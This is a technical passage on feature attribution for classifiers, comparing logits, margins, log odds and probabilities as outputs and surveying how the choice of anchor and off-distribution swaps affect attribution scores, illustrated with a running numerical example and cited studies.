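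### What a single logit may be measuring

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, used shift invariance to question logit gradients, which measure how fast a logit changes as each input value changes. Adding the same function h of the input to every logit adds the gradient of h to every logit's gradient but leaves the loss and its gradient unchanged. They concluded that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. They then had to explain why the logit gradients of ordinary networks often highlight sensible parts of a picture.

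Their proposed answer treats a classifier's logits as an implicit model of the data. Let exp(z_c(x))/Z be the joint probability density of the input x and class c, where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Bayes' rule then gives exactly the softmax probabilities. If all classes are equally common, it follows that

z_c(x) − z_c(x with aᵢ) = log [p(x | c) / p(x with aᵢ | c)]

On this reading, the removal contrast measures how much more typical of class c the input is than the swapped input, according to the implicit density. It does not measure how strongly the feature favours class c over class d, because a feature can make a picture look much more like both a typical cat and a typical dog. The corresponding contrast in the margin does measure this, since it is the change in log [p(x | c)/p(x | d)].

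Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Besides an ordinary network, they trained one with an extra objective that brought its implicit density closer to that of the real data, one with an objective that did the opposite, and one with a penalty on large gradients. They used each network's gradients to choose the least relevant pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's mean value, and measured how well the network still classified the images. The gradients from the density-matched and penalised networks identified unimportant pixels best, and those from the network with the worsened density identified them worst.

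Some of the networks might simply tolerate altered pixels better, so a repeat of the test used the ordinary network as the classifier in every case. Gradients from the density-matched and penalised networks still did better than the ordinary network's own. This result is less strange if logit gradients mostly carry information about what the images look like than if they explain the particular network they come from.

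The experiment doesn't isolate density as the cause. An independent classifier recognised 80 percent of the images generated from the penalised network, against 73 percent for the density-matched network and 59 percent for the ordinary one. The penalised network was trained without an explicit density objective, so smoother gradients may account for part of the improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret left this question open. For pixel-replacement tests, they recommended always checking the change in probability or accuracy rather than in logits.

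They also showed that the gradient of the loss can mislead. Adding a rapid ripple of height ε to the loss changes its value by at most ε but can change its gradient greatly. Swaps are much less vulnerable to this because a contrast subtracts two values of the output, so the ripple can change it by at most 2ε. But the shared function h can distort a single-logit swap as easily as a gradient.

### Margins, centred logits and log-probabilities

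Several outputs avoid the shared function without returning to the plain probability. These are their removal contrasts in the running example, next to those of the logit and the probability:

| Output | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit z_c | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Margin z_c − z_d | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Mean-centred logit | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Log-probability log p_c | 0.5 | 3.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability p_c | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.12 |

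To compute a margin, the user must choose a second class to compare with class c. With 1,000 classes, there are 999 margins for class c, and each can rank the features differently. The runner-up on the original input is a natural choice, but after a swap another class may be the closest competitor.

Mean-centring avoids naming a rival by subtracting the average of all the logits from z_c. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, did this by centring the weights of the final layer, so that a unit contributing equally to all classes would score zero. Shrikumar and colleagues later subtracted the mean contribution over all classes. With K classes, the centred logit is

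z_c − (1/K) Σ_k z_k = (1/K) Σ_k (z_c − z_k)

This is the average of class c's margins against every class, including its margin of zero against itself. With two classes, it is half the margin, so it ranks the features the same way.

With many classes, the average logit can be a poor substitute for the logit of the closest competing class, because centring cancels a function added to every logit but not one added only to the logits of the two leading classes. Suppose the running example has 98 further classes, each with a constant logit of −10. They are so improbable that the probabilities in the first table stay the same to two decimals. Replacing x₁ lowers z_c by 5 and z_d by 4, which lowers the average logit by 0.09. The centred contrast of x₁ is therefore 4.91, and that of x₂ is 3.96. Feature x₁ ranks first again, even though c and d are still the only likely classes.

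The log-probability gives the plausible rivals more weight. Its formula is

log p_c = z_c − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

and its gradient is the sum of p_k(∇z_c − ∇z_k) over the rival classes k. Multiplying by p_c gives the gradient of the probability itself, which Cai derives in this form. An improbable class hardly affects either gradient. But both shrink towards zero when the model is nearly certain, because every rival's p_k is then close to zero. Cai shows a picture of an axolotl to which a network gave a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The heatmap for the probability failed to highlight the animal, while the one for the logit succeeded.

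A finite swap can get out of the flat region, but it may need to be large. The axolotl's log odds are above 34. A swap that lowered log odds of 34.5 by 25 would reduce the probability only from almost 1 to 0.9999.

Cai's remedy is to add the logit and the log-probability together. This keeps the heatmap from vanishing and gives the rivals some influence, but it brings back the shared function, because adding h to every logit adds h to Cai's output as well. The log odds of class c against all the others avoid both problems:

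log [p_c/(1 − p_c)] = z_c − log Σ_{k≠c} exp(z_k)

The log odds of class c, log(p_c/(1 − p_c)), extend the scale behind Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's weight of evidence to several classes. With two classes, the log odds equal the margin. With more, they are close to the margin between c and the other class with the highest logit, provided that logit is well above the rest. If a swap gives a different class the highest logit among the others, the comparison automatically shifts to that class. The gradient of the log odds is an average of the differences ∇z_c − ∇z_k over the other classes k, with weights p_k/(1 − p_c) that add up to 1 however high p_c is. Computing the log odds directly from the logits also avoids the rounding error of subtracting a probability near 1 from 1.

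### When the scales disagree

The log odds and the probability of a class contain the same information, but attributions can rank the features differently on the two scales. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) studied models with two independent, normally distributed features whose contributions add up to the log odds. They computed Shapley values for the log odds, the probability and the accept-or-reject decision, averaging over the possible values of any missing feature.

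In one simulation of a million cases, the log odds had a mean of 1 and the features' contributions had standard deviations of 2 and 1. The top feature for the log odds differed from the top feature for the probability in 5.5 percent of cases, and at least one feature's sign differed in 10.7 percent. When the log odds were compared with the decision instead, the top feature differed in 10.8 percent of cases and at least one sign differed in 23.9 percent. With standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01, the log odds and the probability almost always agreed, because a short stretch of the probability curve is nearly straight.

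Much of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about the missing feature. Kumar and Chandran describe a loan application in which both features add 0.1 to the log odds and the bank accepts anything above zero. One feature varies widely between applicants and the other hardly at all. Learning that the widely varying feature is 0.1 makes acceptance almost certain, because the other feature is unlikely to outweigh it. Learning only the other feature's value leaves the outcome much less certain. The two features therefore get equal scores when the output is the log odds, but the widely varying one scores higher when the output is the probability or the decision.

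A single swap with a fixed anchor has no such uncertainty, so the two scales disagree less. All removal swaps start from the same input, and the probability always rises with the log odds. The two changes therefore have the same sign, and the swap that lowers the log odds most also lowers the probability most. The top feature can differ only when features are ranked by absolute change, so that falls are compared with rises. Suppose the log odds are 3, and one swap lowers them to 1 while another raises them to 6. The second swap changes the log odds more, by 3 rather than 2, but it changes the probability by only 0.04, compared with 0.22 for the first. Matching signs and order aren't guaranteed for a single logit among several, as x₁ and x₂ in the running example show.

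### Matching the output to the question

Explaining why the model chose class c rather than class d requires the margin, which is the difference between their logits. Taking the reference value from class d can make the comparison even more specific. Language model researchers use the same difference to compare two candidate answer tokens. The log odds of c against all other classes are better for explaining what favoured c over all the alternatives.

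The probability is useful when its value has practical consequences. A bank that uses predicted default rates to estimate its losses wants to know whether a feature changes a borrower's risk by 10 percentage points or by 0.1, and the change in log odds doesn't show this. Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the probability when the model is used to estimate default rates, and the decision when it is used to accept or reject applications. But the decision is a coarse output for a single swap. In the running example, replacing either x₁ or x₂ changes the prediction from c to d, so both features score 1, although replacing x₂ moves the margin four times as far.

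A single class's logit is a good choice when it equals the log odds, as in a two-outcome model or a classifier that decides separately whether each of several labels applies. In a softmax model with a logit for every class, a single logit can help show what drives that unit of the network, but it is unreliable evidence about why the model predicted that class.

Advice based on benchmarks is less consistent. Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path from the reference input to the actual input, because these methods are less affected when the probability flattens out. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found instead that such methods did better with logits, that Grad-CAM-type heatmap methods did better with probabilities, and that results for plain gradient methods fluctuated. A logit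 can do well on a benchmark that checks whether attributions match a chosen region and still be open to manipulation by adding the same function to every class's logit.

Comparing these outputs for a swap takes no extra model runs, because each run produces the logits of all the classes, and the margins, log odds and probabilities can be calculated from these. Saving only z_c discards the other logits, which are needed to tell whether a feature supported class c in particular or also raised the logits of other classes.

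## Choosing the anchor

Whichever output a user picks, the contrasts also depend on the anchor, and removal and insertion depend on it in different ways. In the removal contrast of feature i, every other feature keeps the input's value, so the only anchor value that matters is aᵢ. For x₁ in the running example, the removal contrast is

5 − 2a₁ − 3a₁²

This is 5 when a₁ is 0, 3.25 when it is 0.5 and 0 when it is 1, whatever a₂ and a₃ are. The insertion contrast starts from the anchor itself, so it can depend on all of the anchor's values. For x₁ it is

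2(1 − a₁) + 3a₂(1 − a₁²)

This formula gives the rise from 2 to 5 seen earlier when only a₂ changed from 0 to 1.

Someone who computes only removal contrasts therefore needs a suitable replacement value for each feature, but it doesn't matter whether these values make sense together or what the model outputs on the anchor. Both matter for insertion and for any method whose scores have to add up to z_c(x) − z_c(a). Most research on anchors uses one such method, integrated gradients, which adds up the output's gradients along a straight line from the anchor to the input. The findings from this research don't always apply to a single swap.

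One finding that does apply is that features matching the anchor get no credit, as with the empty pixels of the handwritten 4 in the first section. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) used integrated gradients to explain the predictions of Inception V4, an image classifier. With a black anchor, the black parts of a killer whale got no credit. With an anchor of any other solid colour, the pixels of that colour got none.

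### Zero, mean, blur and noise

Zero is a common default anchor. It works when zero means the feature is absent, as when we ask how much a borrower's three late payments added to the score compared with none. It fails when zero means something else. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of blood sugar in a medical model. A level of zero would be fatal, so an anchor of zero compares every patient with someone in an extreme emergency, rather than with a patient whose blood sugar is unknown, as intended.

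Many analysts standardise their columns by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which makes an anchor of zeros a mean anchor, as Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) note in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*. Using a mean anchor compares the input with an average case, which may not exist. For example, the average of a yes-or-no column is a fraction that no record contains. According to *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025), the mean of a collection of tissue slides also tends to favour whichever class is most common.

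For photographs, the anchor can be a blurred copy of the input, so that the scores measure what the fine detail contributed. Blurring barely changes a pixel in a plain area, because the pixel looks much like its neighbours, so it gets a low score. An anchor of random noise isn't biased toward any colour, but some of its values will be close to the input's, and those pixels will score low by chance.

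Sturmfels and colleagues also tried setting every pixel to whichever end of its range was further from its original value. This removes the blind spots, but the anchor then resembles a photographic negative of the input. It still contains a lot of information about the input, so it can't represent missing information.

*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2025) describes these problems as biases in the explanation that come from the anchor, not the model. It illustrates them with altered photographs. After changes to brightness or colour saturation, integrated gradients with a black anchor missed dark parts of objects, such as the hull of a boat. A blurred anchor failed on blurred pictures, and a noisy one gave very different scores to neighbouring pixels of the same object. The first two problems should also affect single swaps, because replacing a value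 with a similar one usually changes the logit very little.

### One real case or the average of many

If the anchor is a real case, the attribution compares the input with that case. The anchor's values have at least occurred together, but swapping one into the input may still produce a combination that never occurs. The comparison is difficult because two cases differ in many ways unrelated to the class. For example, two chest X-rays differ in the patient's size and the angle of the shot as well as in the disease.

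Averaging over many anchors makes the scores depend less on any one of them. The user computes the contrast with each anchor and takes the mean, which for removal gives

average removal contrast = z_c(x) − average of z_c(x with aᵢ) over the anchors

Averaging the removal contrasts over the reference cases can give a different result from using the average case as the anchor. In the running example, suppose x₁ is 0 in half of the reference cases and 1 in the other half. The removal contrasts are 5 and 0, so their average is 2.5. The mean anchor has a₁ = 0.5 and gives a contrast of 3.25. The two methods agree when the logit is linear in the feature, as it is for x₃.

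Large effects of opposite sign can also cancel out in an average. If x₃ is 0 in half of the reference cases and 2 in the rest, its contrasts are 0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero. A user who saw only the average might conclude that the model does not use x₃. Looking at the spread of the contrasts as well as their mean prevents this mistake.

Averaging takes more computation. Removal contrasts for 20 features take 21 model runs with one anchor and up to 1,001 with 50 anchors. The user also has to decide which cases to average over. The main reason for declining the credit applicant in the first section depended on which group of passing applicants served as the reference.

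Sturmfels and colleagues tested several anchors on 1,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly. They ranked the pixels by their scores, replaced the top-ranked ones with either a mean value or blurred pixels, and tracked how fast the logit fell. Anchors drawn from the training images or from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred anchor did just as well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. When they instead replaced a box around the centre of mass of the scores, all the anchors performed about equally, and only slightly better than random scores. They didn't name a best anchor.

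The result for blurring points to a general problem with such tests. A test that removes pixels has to replace them with something, so the tester is choosing a second anchor. Scores computed with a similar anchor then have an advantage that has little to do with how well they explain the model.

### Why a good approximation can be a poor explanation

For numerical analysts, a good anchor lets the first few pieces of the anchored decomposition approximate the whole function. Zhang, Choi and Karniadakis (2011), in *Anchor Points Matter in ANOVA Decomposition*, found that the approximation error depends strongly on the anchor. Gao and Hesthaven (2010), in *On ANOVA Expansions and Strategies for Choosing the Anchor Point*, compared several strategies and recommended the centre point of a sparse grid, a set of sample points that makes integration over many variables practical.

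The running example shows why a central point helps. Suppose that all three features range evenly from 0 to 1, and approximate the logit by the anchor's logit plus the single-feature terms. What this leaves out is the interaction between x₁ and x₂, which for a general anchor is

3(x₁² − a₁²)(x₂ − a₂)

With the anchor at (0, 0, 0), the error reaches 3 and averages 0.5. With the anchor at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), it never exceeds 1.125 in size and averages 0.19.

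The central anchor is better for approximation. But if x₁ records whether an applicant has defaulted before, no applicant can have a value of 0.5, and moving a₁ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the removal contrast of x₁ from 5 to 3.25 for reasons unrelated to the applicant's question.

The conflict is even greater if the approximation only has to be accurate near the input. The input itself is then an excellent anchor, because the neglected interaction is zero there and small nearby. But it is useless for explaining the classification, because every feature equals its anchor value and scores zero.

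### A case from the rival class

A user who wants to know why the model chose class c rather than class d can take the anchor from class d. For a declined loan application, the anchor would come from an approved one. The comparison leaves out whatever the two cases share, which is useful if the shared features are irrelevant but a problem if the user wanted to know about them.

Vu and colleagues chose anchors this way for classifiers of tissue slides. Such a classifier cuts a slide into many small patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers and predicts from all of them whether the slide contains a tumour. To explain the output for a tumour slide, they sampled the anchor's patches from 30 slides without tumours. They argue that an anchor of zeros may have an unintended meaning in the converted numbers and that randomly chosen patches may come from the same class as the input.

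Their experiments don't test this argument, because every method that needed an anchor used the same one. The closest available comparison is with the plain gradient, which has no anchor. Vu and colleagues scored each method by starting from patches of the opposite class, adding the slide's own patches in order of importance and measuring how early the correct label appeared. On slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, the plain gradient scored 0.893 with one classifier and 0.961 with another. Integrated gradients with the opposite-class anchor scored 0.891 and 0.962, so the anchor made no visible difference to integrated gradients here.

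Vu and colleagues' own method did better with the first classifier, scoring 0.950, and about the same with the second, scoring 0.965. But it explains a different output, the squared distance between the logits of the input and those of the anchor, summed over all classes. In the running example with the rival class d and an anchor of zeros, z_c rises by 6.5 and z_d by 4, so the squared distance is 58.25. It would be the same if both logits fell by those amounts. A high score for a patch therefore means that the patch moved the logits away from the anchor's, but not that it supported the tumour class.

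For single swaps on such slides, the choice between removal and insertion probably matters more than the exact anchor. One tumour patch is enough to make a slide positive, so the correct answer behaves like a maximum over the patches. If a slide has many tumour patches, replacing one with a healthy patch may change almost nothing. Inserting that tumour patch into a healthy slide could change the prediction.

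### The nearest input with a different classification

A counterfactual here is an altered version of the input that the model puts in a different class, usually with as few or as small changes as possible. Using it as the anchor measures how much each change matters. Unchanged features score zero, however much they contributed to the logit.

Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, take a counterfactual that some other method has found and divide the change in the model's score among the changed features. They offer two ways of doing this:

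- The greedy method changes one feature at a time, always choosing the one that moves the score furthest towards the other class, and credits each feature with the movement at its step.
- CounterShapley averages each feature's effect over all the orders in which the changes could happen.

In one example, a credit card applicant would go from rejected to approved with a higher salary and an age of 28 instead of 20. CounterShapley attributes 53.3 percent of the rise in the score to the salary and 46.7 percent to the age. With K changed features, CounterShapley needs the model's output for all 2ᴷ combinations, whereas the number of runs for the greedy method grows only with the square of K. Keeping K small therefore reduces computation, and many counterfactual searches are already designed to do that.

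Suppose that the running example predicts class c when the logit is zero or higher and that each feature can only be 0 or 1. The counterfactual with the fewest changes is (0, 0, 1), which lowers the logit from 5.5 to −0.5. The methods divide the difference of 6 as follows:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal contrast | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Insertion contrast | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
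| Greedy | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| CounterShapley | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 6 |

The greedy method changes x₁ first and so gives it credit for the whole interaction, while CounterShapley splits the interaction equally.

Meulemeester and colleagues require that no smaller set of the changes would alter the class. Restoring the original value of any one changed feature therefore restores the original class. In the example, inserting x₁ into the counterfactual raises the logit to 1.5, and inserting x₂ raises it to 0.5. Every changed feature passes this insertion test, so only the size of the contrasts can distinguish them. If there are at least two changes, no single removal alters the class.

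The nearest input in another class depends on how the search measures distance. One measure may lead to a reference with a single large change and another to a reference with several small ones, so a feature that changes in one may be unchanged in the other and score zero. For photographs, the nearest image in another class may differ from the input only in ways too small to see, which are of little use to someone who wants to know which object the network recognised.

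### Counterfactual anchors in medical images

Fixed anchors are difficult to use with medical images because a disease can show up as the absence of something. In recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, for example, low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are missing. Replacing these values with zeros changes them very little, so the abnormality stays hidden.

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) use a healthy version of the patient's own image as the anchor. They want the anchor to be neutral for the model, plausible as a medical image, and close to the input. Because no healthy copy of a sick patient's scan exists, they generate one. One generator compresses the image into a short code, uses feedback from the classifier to move the code towards the healthy class, and decodes it. The other adds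 noise to the image, then removes it while steering towards a healthy result, without using the classifier.

Geiger and colleagues prove two propositions about integrated gradients in the ideal case, where the anchor is neutral and differs from the input only in the features responsible for the disease. All other features then score zero, and the scores of the responsible features add up to the whole change in the output. If features are instead swapped one at a time, the other features still score zero, but the scores of the responsible features may not add up to the whole change because those features can interact.

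The other proposition deals with imperfect anchors. Write a* for the ideal anchor and b for the one in use. If the gradient is bounded and doesn't change too abruptly, then

‖scores with b − scores with a*‖ ≤ C ‖b − a*‖

where C doesn't depend on b. A similar bound for removal contrasts is easier to derive. The contrasts of feature i with the two anchors both start from z_c(x), so they differ by z_c(x with a*ᵢ) − z_c(x with bᵢ). These two inputs differ only in feature i, so the difference is at most the steepest slope between them times |bᵢ − a*ᵢ|.

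Because this is only an upper limit, a closer anchor can give worse scores. Suppose the ideal anchor in the running example is (0, 1, 1), which gives removal contrasts of 5, 0 and 0. The anchor (0.5, 1, 1) is 0.5 away, and its score for x₁ is off by 1.75. The anchor (0, 1, 0) is twice as far away, but its only error is 0.5, in the score for x₃. Integrated gradients gives the same scores here, because x₁ and x₂ never change together.

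Geiger and colleagues compared anchors on oesophageal recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans, using integrated gradients or an average of it over several anchors. These are the shares of the total score that fell outside the annotated diseased region, so lower is better:

| Anchor | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred input | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
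| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| One healthy image | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactual from a code | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual from noise removal | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Images of other healthy people were little better as anchors than zeros on two of the datasets and worse on the brain scans. The anchor had to resemble the patient as well as be healthy. The gain from resemblance was small on the chest X-rays, where one of the two counterfactuals did slightly worse than a blurred image.

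In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues added tumour-like shapes to healthy brain scans, so that the original scans were exact counterfactuals. As they moved the anchor from the exact counterfactual through the generated counterfactuals to zeros, the attributions gradually matched the added shapes less well.

These results measure agreement with the annotation, which may not match what the classifier relied on. Suppose a classifier recognises sick patients by a hospital's label in the corner of the image, and the generator leaves the label unchanged. The label then scores zero, and the explanation looks medically sensible but omits the feature the classifier used.

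When Geiger and colleagues restricted the scores to the annotated region, replacing the top-scoring pixels should have reduced the classifier's confidence especially fast, but it often didn't, which fits this worry. They couldn't tell whether the classifier was using information outside the region or the replaced pixels had distorted the image. Still, the anchors alone don't account for the improvement. The raw difference between the image and its counterfactual, without any gradients, had 87 to 97 percent of its total outside the annotated region.

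### Anchors with a neutral output

Some researchers choose the anchor by the model's output rather than by its feature values. Izzo and colleagues require it to lie on the decision boundary, where the prediction favors neither decision. If the probability threshold is 0.5, the anchor's log odds are zero, so the scores of a complete method add up to the input's own log odds.

Many inputs can satisfy this requirement. Izzo and colleagues narrow them down with a fairness rule, which puts every feature at the same percentile of its distribution, counted in the direction that raises the output. As the percentile goes from 0 to 100, the output moves continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so it must cross the threshold at some percentile. Their proof covers single-layer networks. For deeper networks, they repeat the search backwards through the layers, and the computation required grows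 exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

In the running example, with z_c as the log odds and every feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule gives an anchor of about (0.27, 0.27, 0.27). Here it is next to two other anchors that also have a logit of zero:

| Neutral anchor | Removal contrasts | Insertion contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 3.25, 4 and 0.5 | 1, 1.75 and 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 5, 0 and 0.5 | 5, 0 and 0.5 |
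| (0.27, 0.27, 0.27) | 4.24, 2.92 and 0.37 | 2.21, 0.89 and 0.37 |

Izzo and colleagues tested their anchor with Shapley values on 100 synthetic datasets and on records of credit card defaults. It was the only anchor with which the model's log odds moved steadily to zero as they removed features. This largely follows from the anchor's definition, since an input made entirely of neutral values has log odds of zero. In a separate test, they replaced the top-ranked features with averages and retrained the model. Averaging over the data gave the best ranking on the synthetic datasets, and the neutral anchor did so on the credit card records.

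For removal contrasts, the anchor's value for a feature should not itself be evidence for a class. A neutral output for the whole anchor doesn't ensure this, because each swap uses only one of the anchor's values. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) gives the example of the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a language model rated as negative. Tests suggested that "plot" was the second most important word for that rating. But in the variant "plot is fun but vague", replacing "plot" with "script" raised the probability of a negative rating from 0.71 to 0.82. "Plot" therefore appeared to count against a negative rating, because "script" had brought in negative evidence of its own.

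To address this, Lu uses replacements that are uninformative about the class, meaning that the probability of the class given the replacement equals its overall probability. Lu notes that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for the replacement to be uninformative in combination with other words.

### Letting the model find its own anchor

Choi and colleagues build a new anchor for each image and model, in three steps:

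1. Make a copy of the model and change its weights slightly in the direction that most increases its error on this image, so that it partly unlearns the image.
2. Look for a small change to the image that makes the original model's predictions match those of the altered copy on the unchanged image.
3. Use the changed image as the anchor for integrated gradients.

The method then scores pixels by how much more confident they make the model about this image than about a nearby one with less of the evidence the model had learned. Choi and colleagues compared the method with ordinary integrated gradients on six image classifiers. When they inserted the highest-scoring pixels first, the area under the confidence curve was between 0.56 and 0.71, compared with 0.21 to 0.38 for integrated gradients. Deleting those pixels first also lowered confidence faster on all six.

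The scores of random groups of pixels still correlated only weakly with the groups' effect on the prediction, at 0.06 to 0.18, but the correlation for ordinary integrated gradients was only 0.05 to 0.11. The scores were also more robust to small, deliberate changes to the image. However, the robustness results for two of the networks are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

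This anchor is poorly suited to swapping one pixel at a time. Its Euclidean distance from the input is at most 0.25. A 224 by 224 image in three colours has about 150,000 values, so the typical change per value is at most about 0.0006. Integrated gradients can add up the contributions of many such changes, but a single change would barely move the logit.

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) specify only the output, a reference prediction that gives every class the same probability. An algorithm gradually changes the input to bring the model's prediction closer to this reference. The final input is the anchor, which may not be exactly neutral. On five of six networks, the sizes of the resulting scores matched the rise in confidence during pixel insertion better than those of ten other methods. A method based on blurring did best on the simpler insertion and deletion tests. Martino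 and Tschiatschek suggest that this may be partly because those tests also blurred the pixels, the same advantage that blurred anchors had in 2020.

### Is there a neutral anchor, or only a question?

People who look for a neutral anchor are reasonably concerned that a company free to choose any anchor could pick one that hides the model's use of an embarrassing feature. For example, comparing a male applicant only with other men would give sex a score of zero, even if the model used no other feature. A rule that fixes the anchor in advance would prevent this. Where a decision has a real threshold, an anchor at that threshold is also a natural starting point, because the scores of a complete method then add up to the margin by which the applicant passed or failed.

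But a neutral output doesn't determine the anchor, so each of these proposals needs a further rule to select one input, whether equal percentiles, a small distance or the end of a particular search. These rules reflect different ideas of a fair comparison, and nothing in the model makes one of them correct.

An input can also contain evidence and still get a neutral prediction. A classifier may assign cat and dog the same probability when a picture shows both, just as it might when the picture shows neither. In the running example, the anchor (0, 1, 0) is neutral only because its second feature adds 1 to a logit that would otherwise be −1. Martino and Tschiatschek treat equal probabilities as the absence of information, but even they let the user choose a reference that favours another class or represents a tie between two.

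The anchor should fit the question being asked, and only some questions require a neutral anchor. A loan applicant who asks why she missed the threshold needs an anchor at the threshold. If she asks why her colleague got a loan and she didn't, the right anchor is the colleague's application, however far above the threshold it was.

When the question doesn't determine which anchor to use, scores from several defensible anchors can indicate which conclusions depend on the anchor. With all three neutral anchors above, x₁ outranks x₃ in both contrasts, but the rank of x₂ varies from first to last.

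## Swapped inputs that never occur in the data

Even a well-chosen reference value can produce a swapped input that is off-distribution, meaning unlike the data used to train the model. Suppose one person is 195 cm tall and weighs 95 kg, and another is 150 cm tall and weighs 45 kg. Both are ordinary, but giving the first person the second person's weight creates a 195 cm adult who weighs 45 kg, and a medical model's training data probably contain nobody like that. A typical photograph becomes just as unusual when a grey square covers its middle.

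When a swap produces an input that never occurs in the data, the change in the logit combines the effect of losing the feature with the model's response to the input being unusual. Comparing the logit before and after one swap can't separate the two.

### What the training data leave open

In the running example, suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training case, either both 0 or both 1. Now add a term that is zero whenever they agree:

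new logit = z_c + k(x₁ − x₂)²

For any k, the new model gives the same output as the old one on all the training data. But swapping only one of the two features makes their values differ, which adds k to the logit. The removal contrasts become 5 − k, 4 − k and 0.5, and the insertion contrasts become 2 + k, 1 + k and 0.5. With k = 5, the removal contrasts are 0, −1 and 0.5, so x₃ now ranks first.

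Swapping x₁ and x₂ for their reference values as a block avoids the problem. The input changes from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 1), the two features agree in both inputs, and the contrast is 6 for every k. The block score doesn't divide the 6 between the two features, and the training data don't determine how to divide it.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to off-distribution swaps because people expect an explanation to show how the model learned to use features as evidence. Off-distribution outputs depend heavily on unrelated factors, such as the random starting weights and the designer's settings. The paper rejects a common complaint that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. It argues that, for one trained model,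 replacing the features is unambiguously what caused the change.

Swapping a feature with a reference value can produce an input that never occurs in the data. For example, a language model might be trained to rate the sentiment of single words, and a user might score a word by replacing it with a mask token that never appeared in that training. Every word's score then depends on the model's output for the mask, but the model was never trained on what that output should be.

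### Blank patches and missing words

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the effect of blanking parts of photographs. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, requires a complete rectangular image, so they blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which converts each patch into a separate token, so they could leave patches out entirely.

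When parts of a picture of a flatworm were blacked out, ResNet-50 predicted a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts were missing. The transformer predicted a flatworm or a sea slug. Randomly blacking out half of each test image pushed ResNet-50's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were removed first, so the loss of important evidence can't fully explain the changes.

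Jain and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, and its predictions became much more stable. This is good evidence that much of the original instability arose because the model was unfamiliar with blacked-out images, since these images contained no more information than before.

The fill colour also affected the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours for the blanked patches. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked patches from different colours agreed only slightly more than random rankings would.

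These experiments blanked many patches at once, so they probably overstate the problem for a single removal, which leaves most of the photograph intact. The problem is much greater for insertion into a blank anchor, where the image contains only one patch of the photograph.

For text, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa on two classification tasks. They removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least when they replaced tokens with the mask token or stopped the model from attending to them. Setting a token's internal representation to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token.

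Filling the gaps with likely words from another language model regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method, even though the filled-in text should look the most natural. Accuracy is only a rough measure of how familiar an input is. Replacing "bad" with "good" gives a natural review with the opposite sentiment, so a model that classifies the new text correctly will get the original label wrong.

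### Training for missing features, or correcting the output

Hase and colleagues propose also training the model on a copy of every training example, with 50 to 95 percent of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. This improved accuracy on inputs with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the removal methods they used in retraining. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

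Retraining is suitable if the retrained model is the one that goes into use, though it doesn't explain the old model. It also changes what a removal score measures. A network trained on incomplete inputs learns to predict the class from the remaining features, so it can use one feature to make up for a missing correlated feature. Its scores may therefore be small for features that the others predict well.

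A recent alternative leaves the network unchanged and corrects only its logits. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, begin with a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels as showing a tumour. Masking irrelevant parts of the scan changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Their method, MCal, replaces the vector of logits z with

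R(z) = Wz + b

It fits the matrix W and vector b so that the corrected predictions on incomplete inputs match the model's original predictions on the complete ones.

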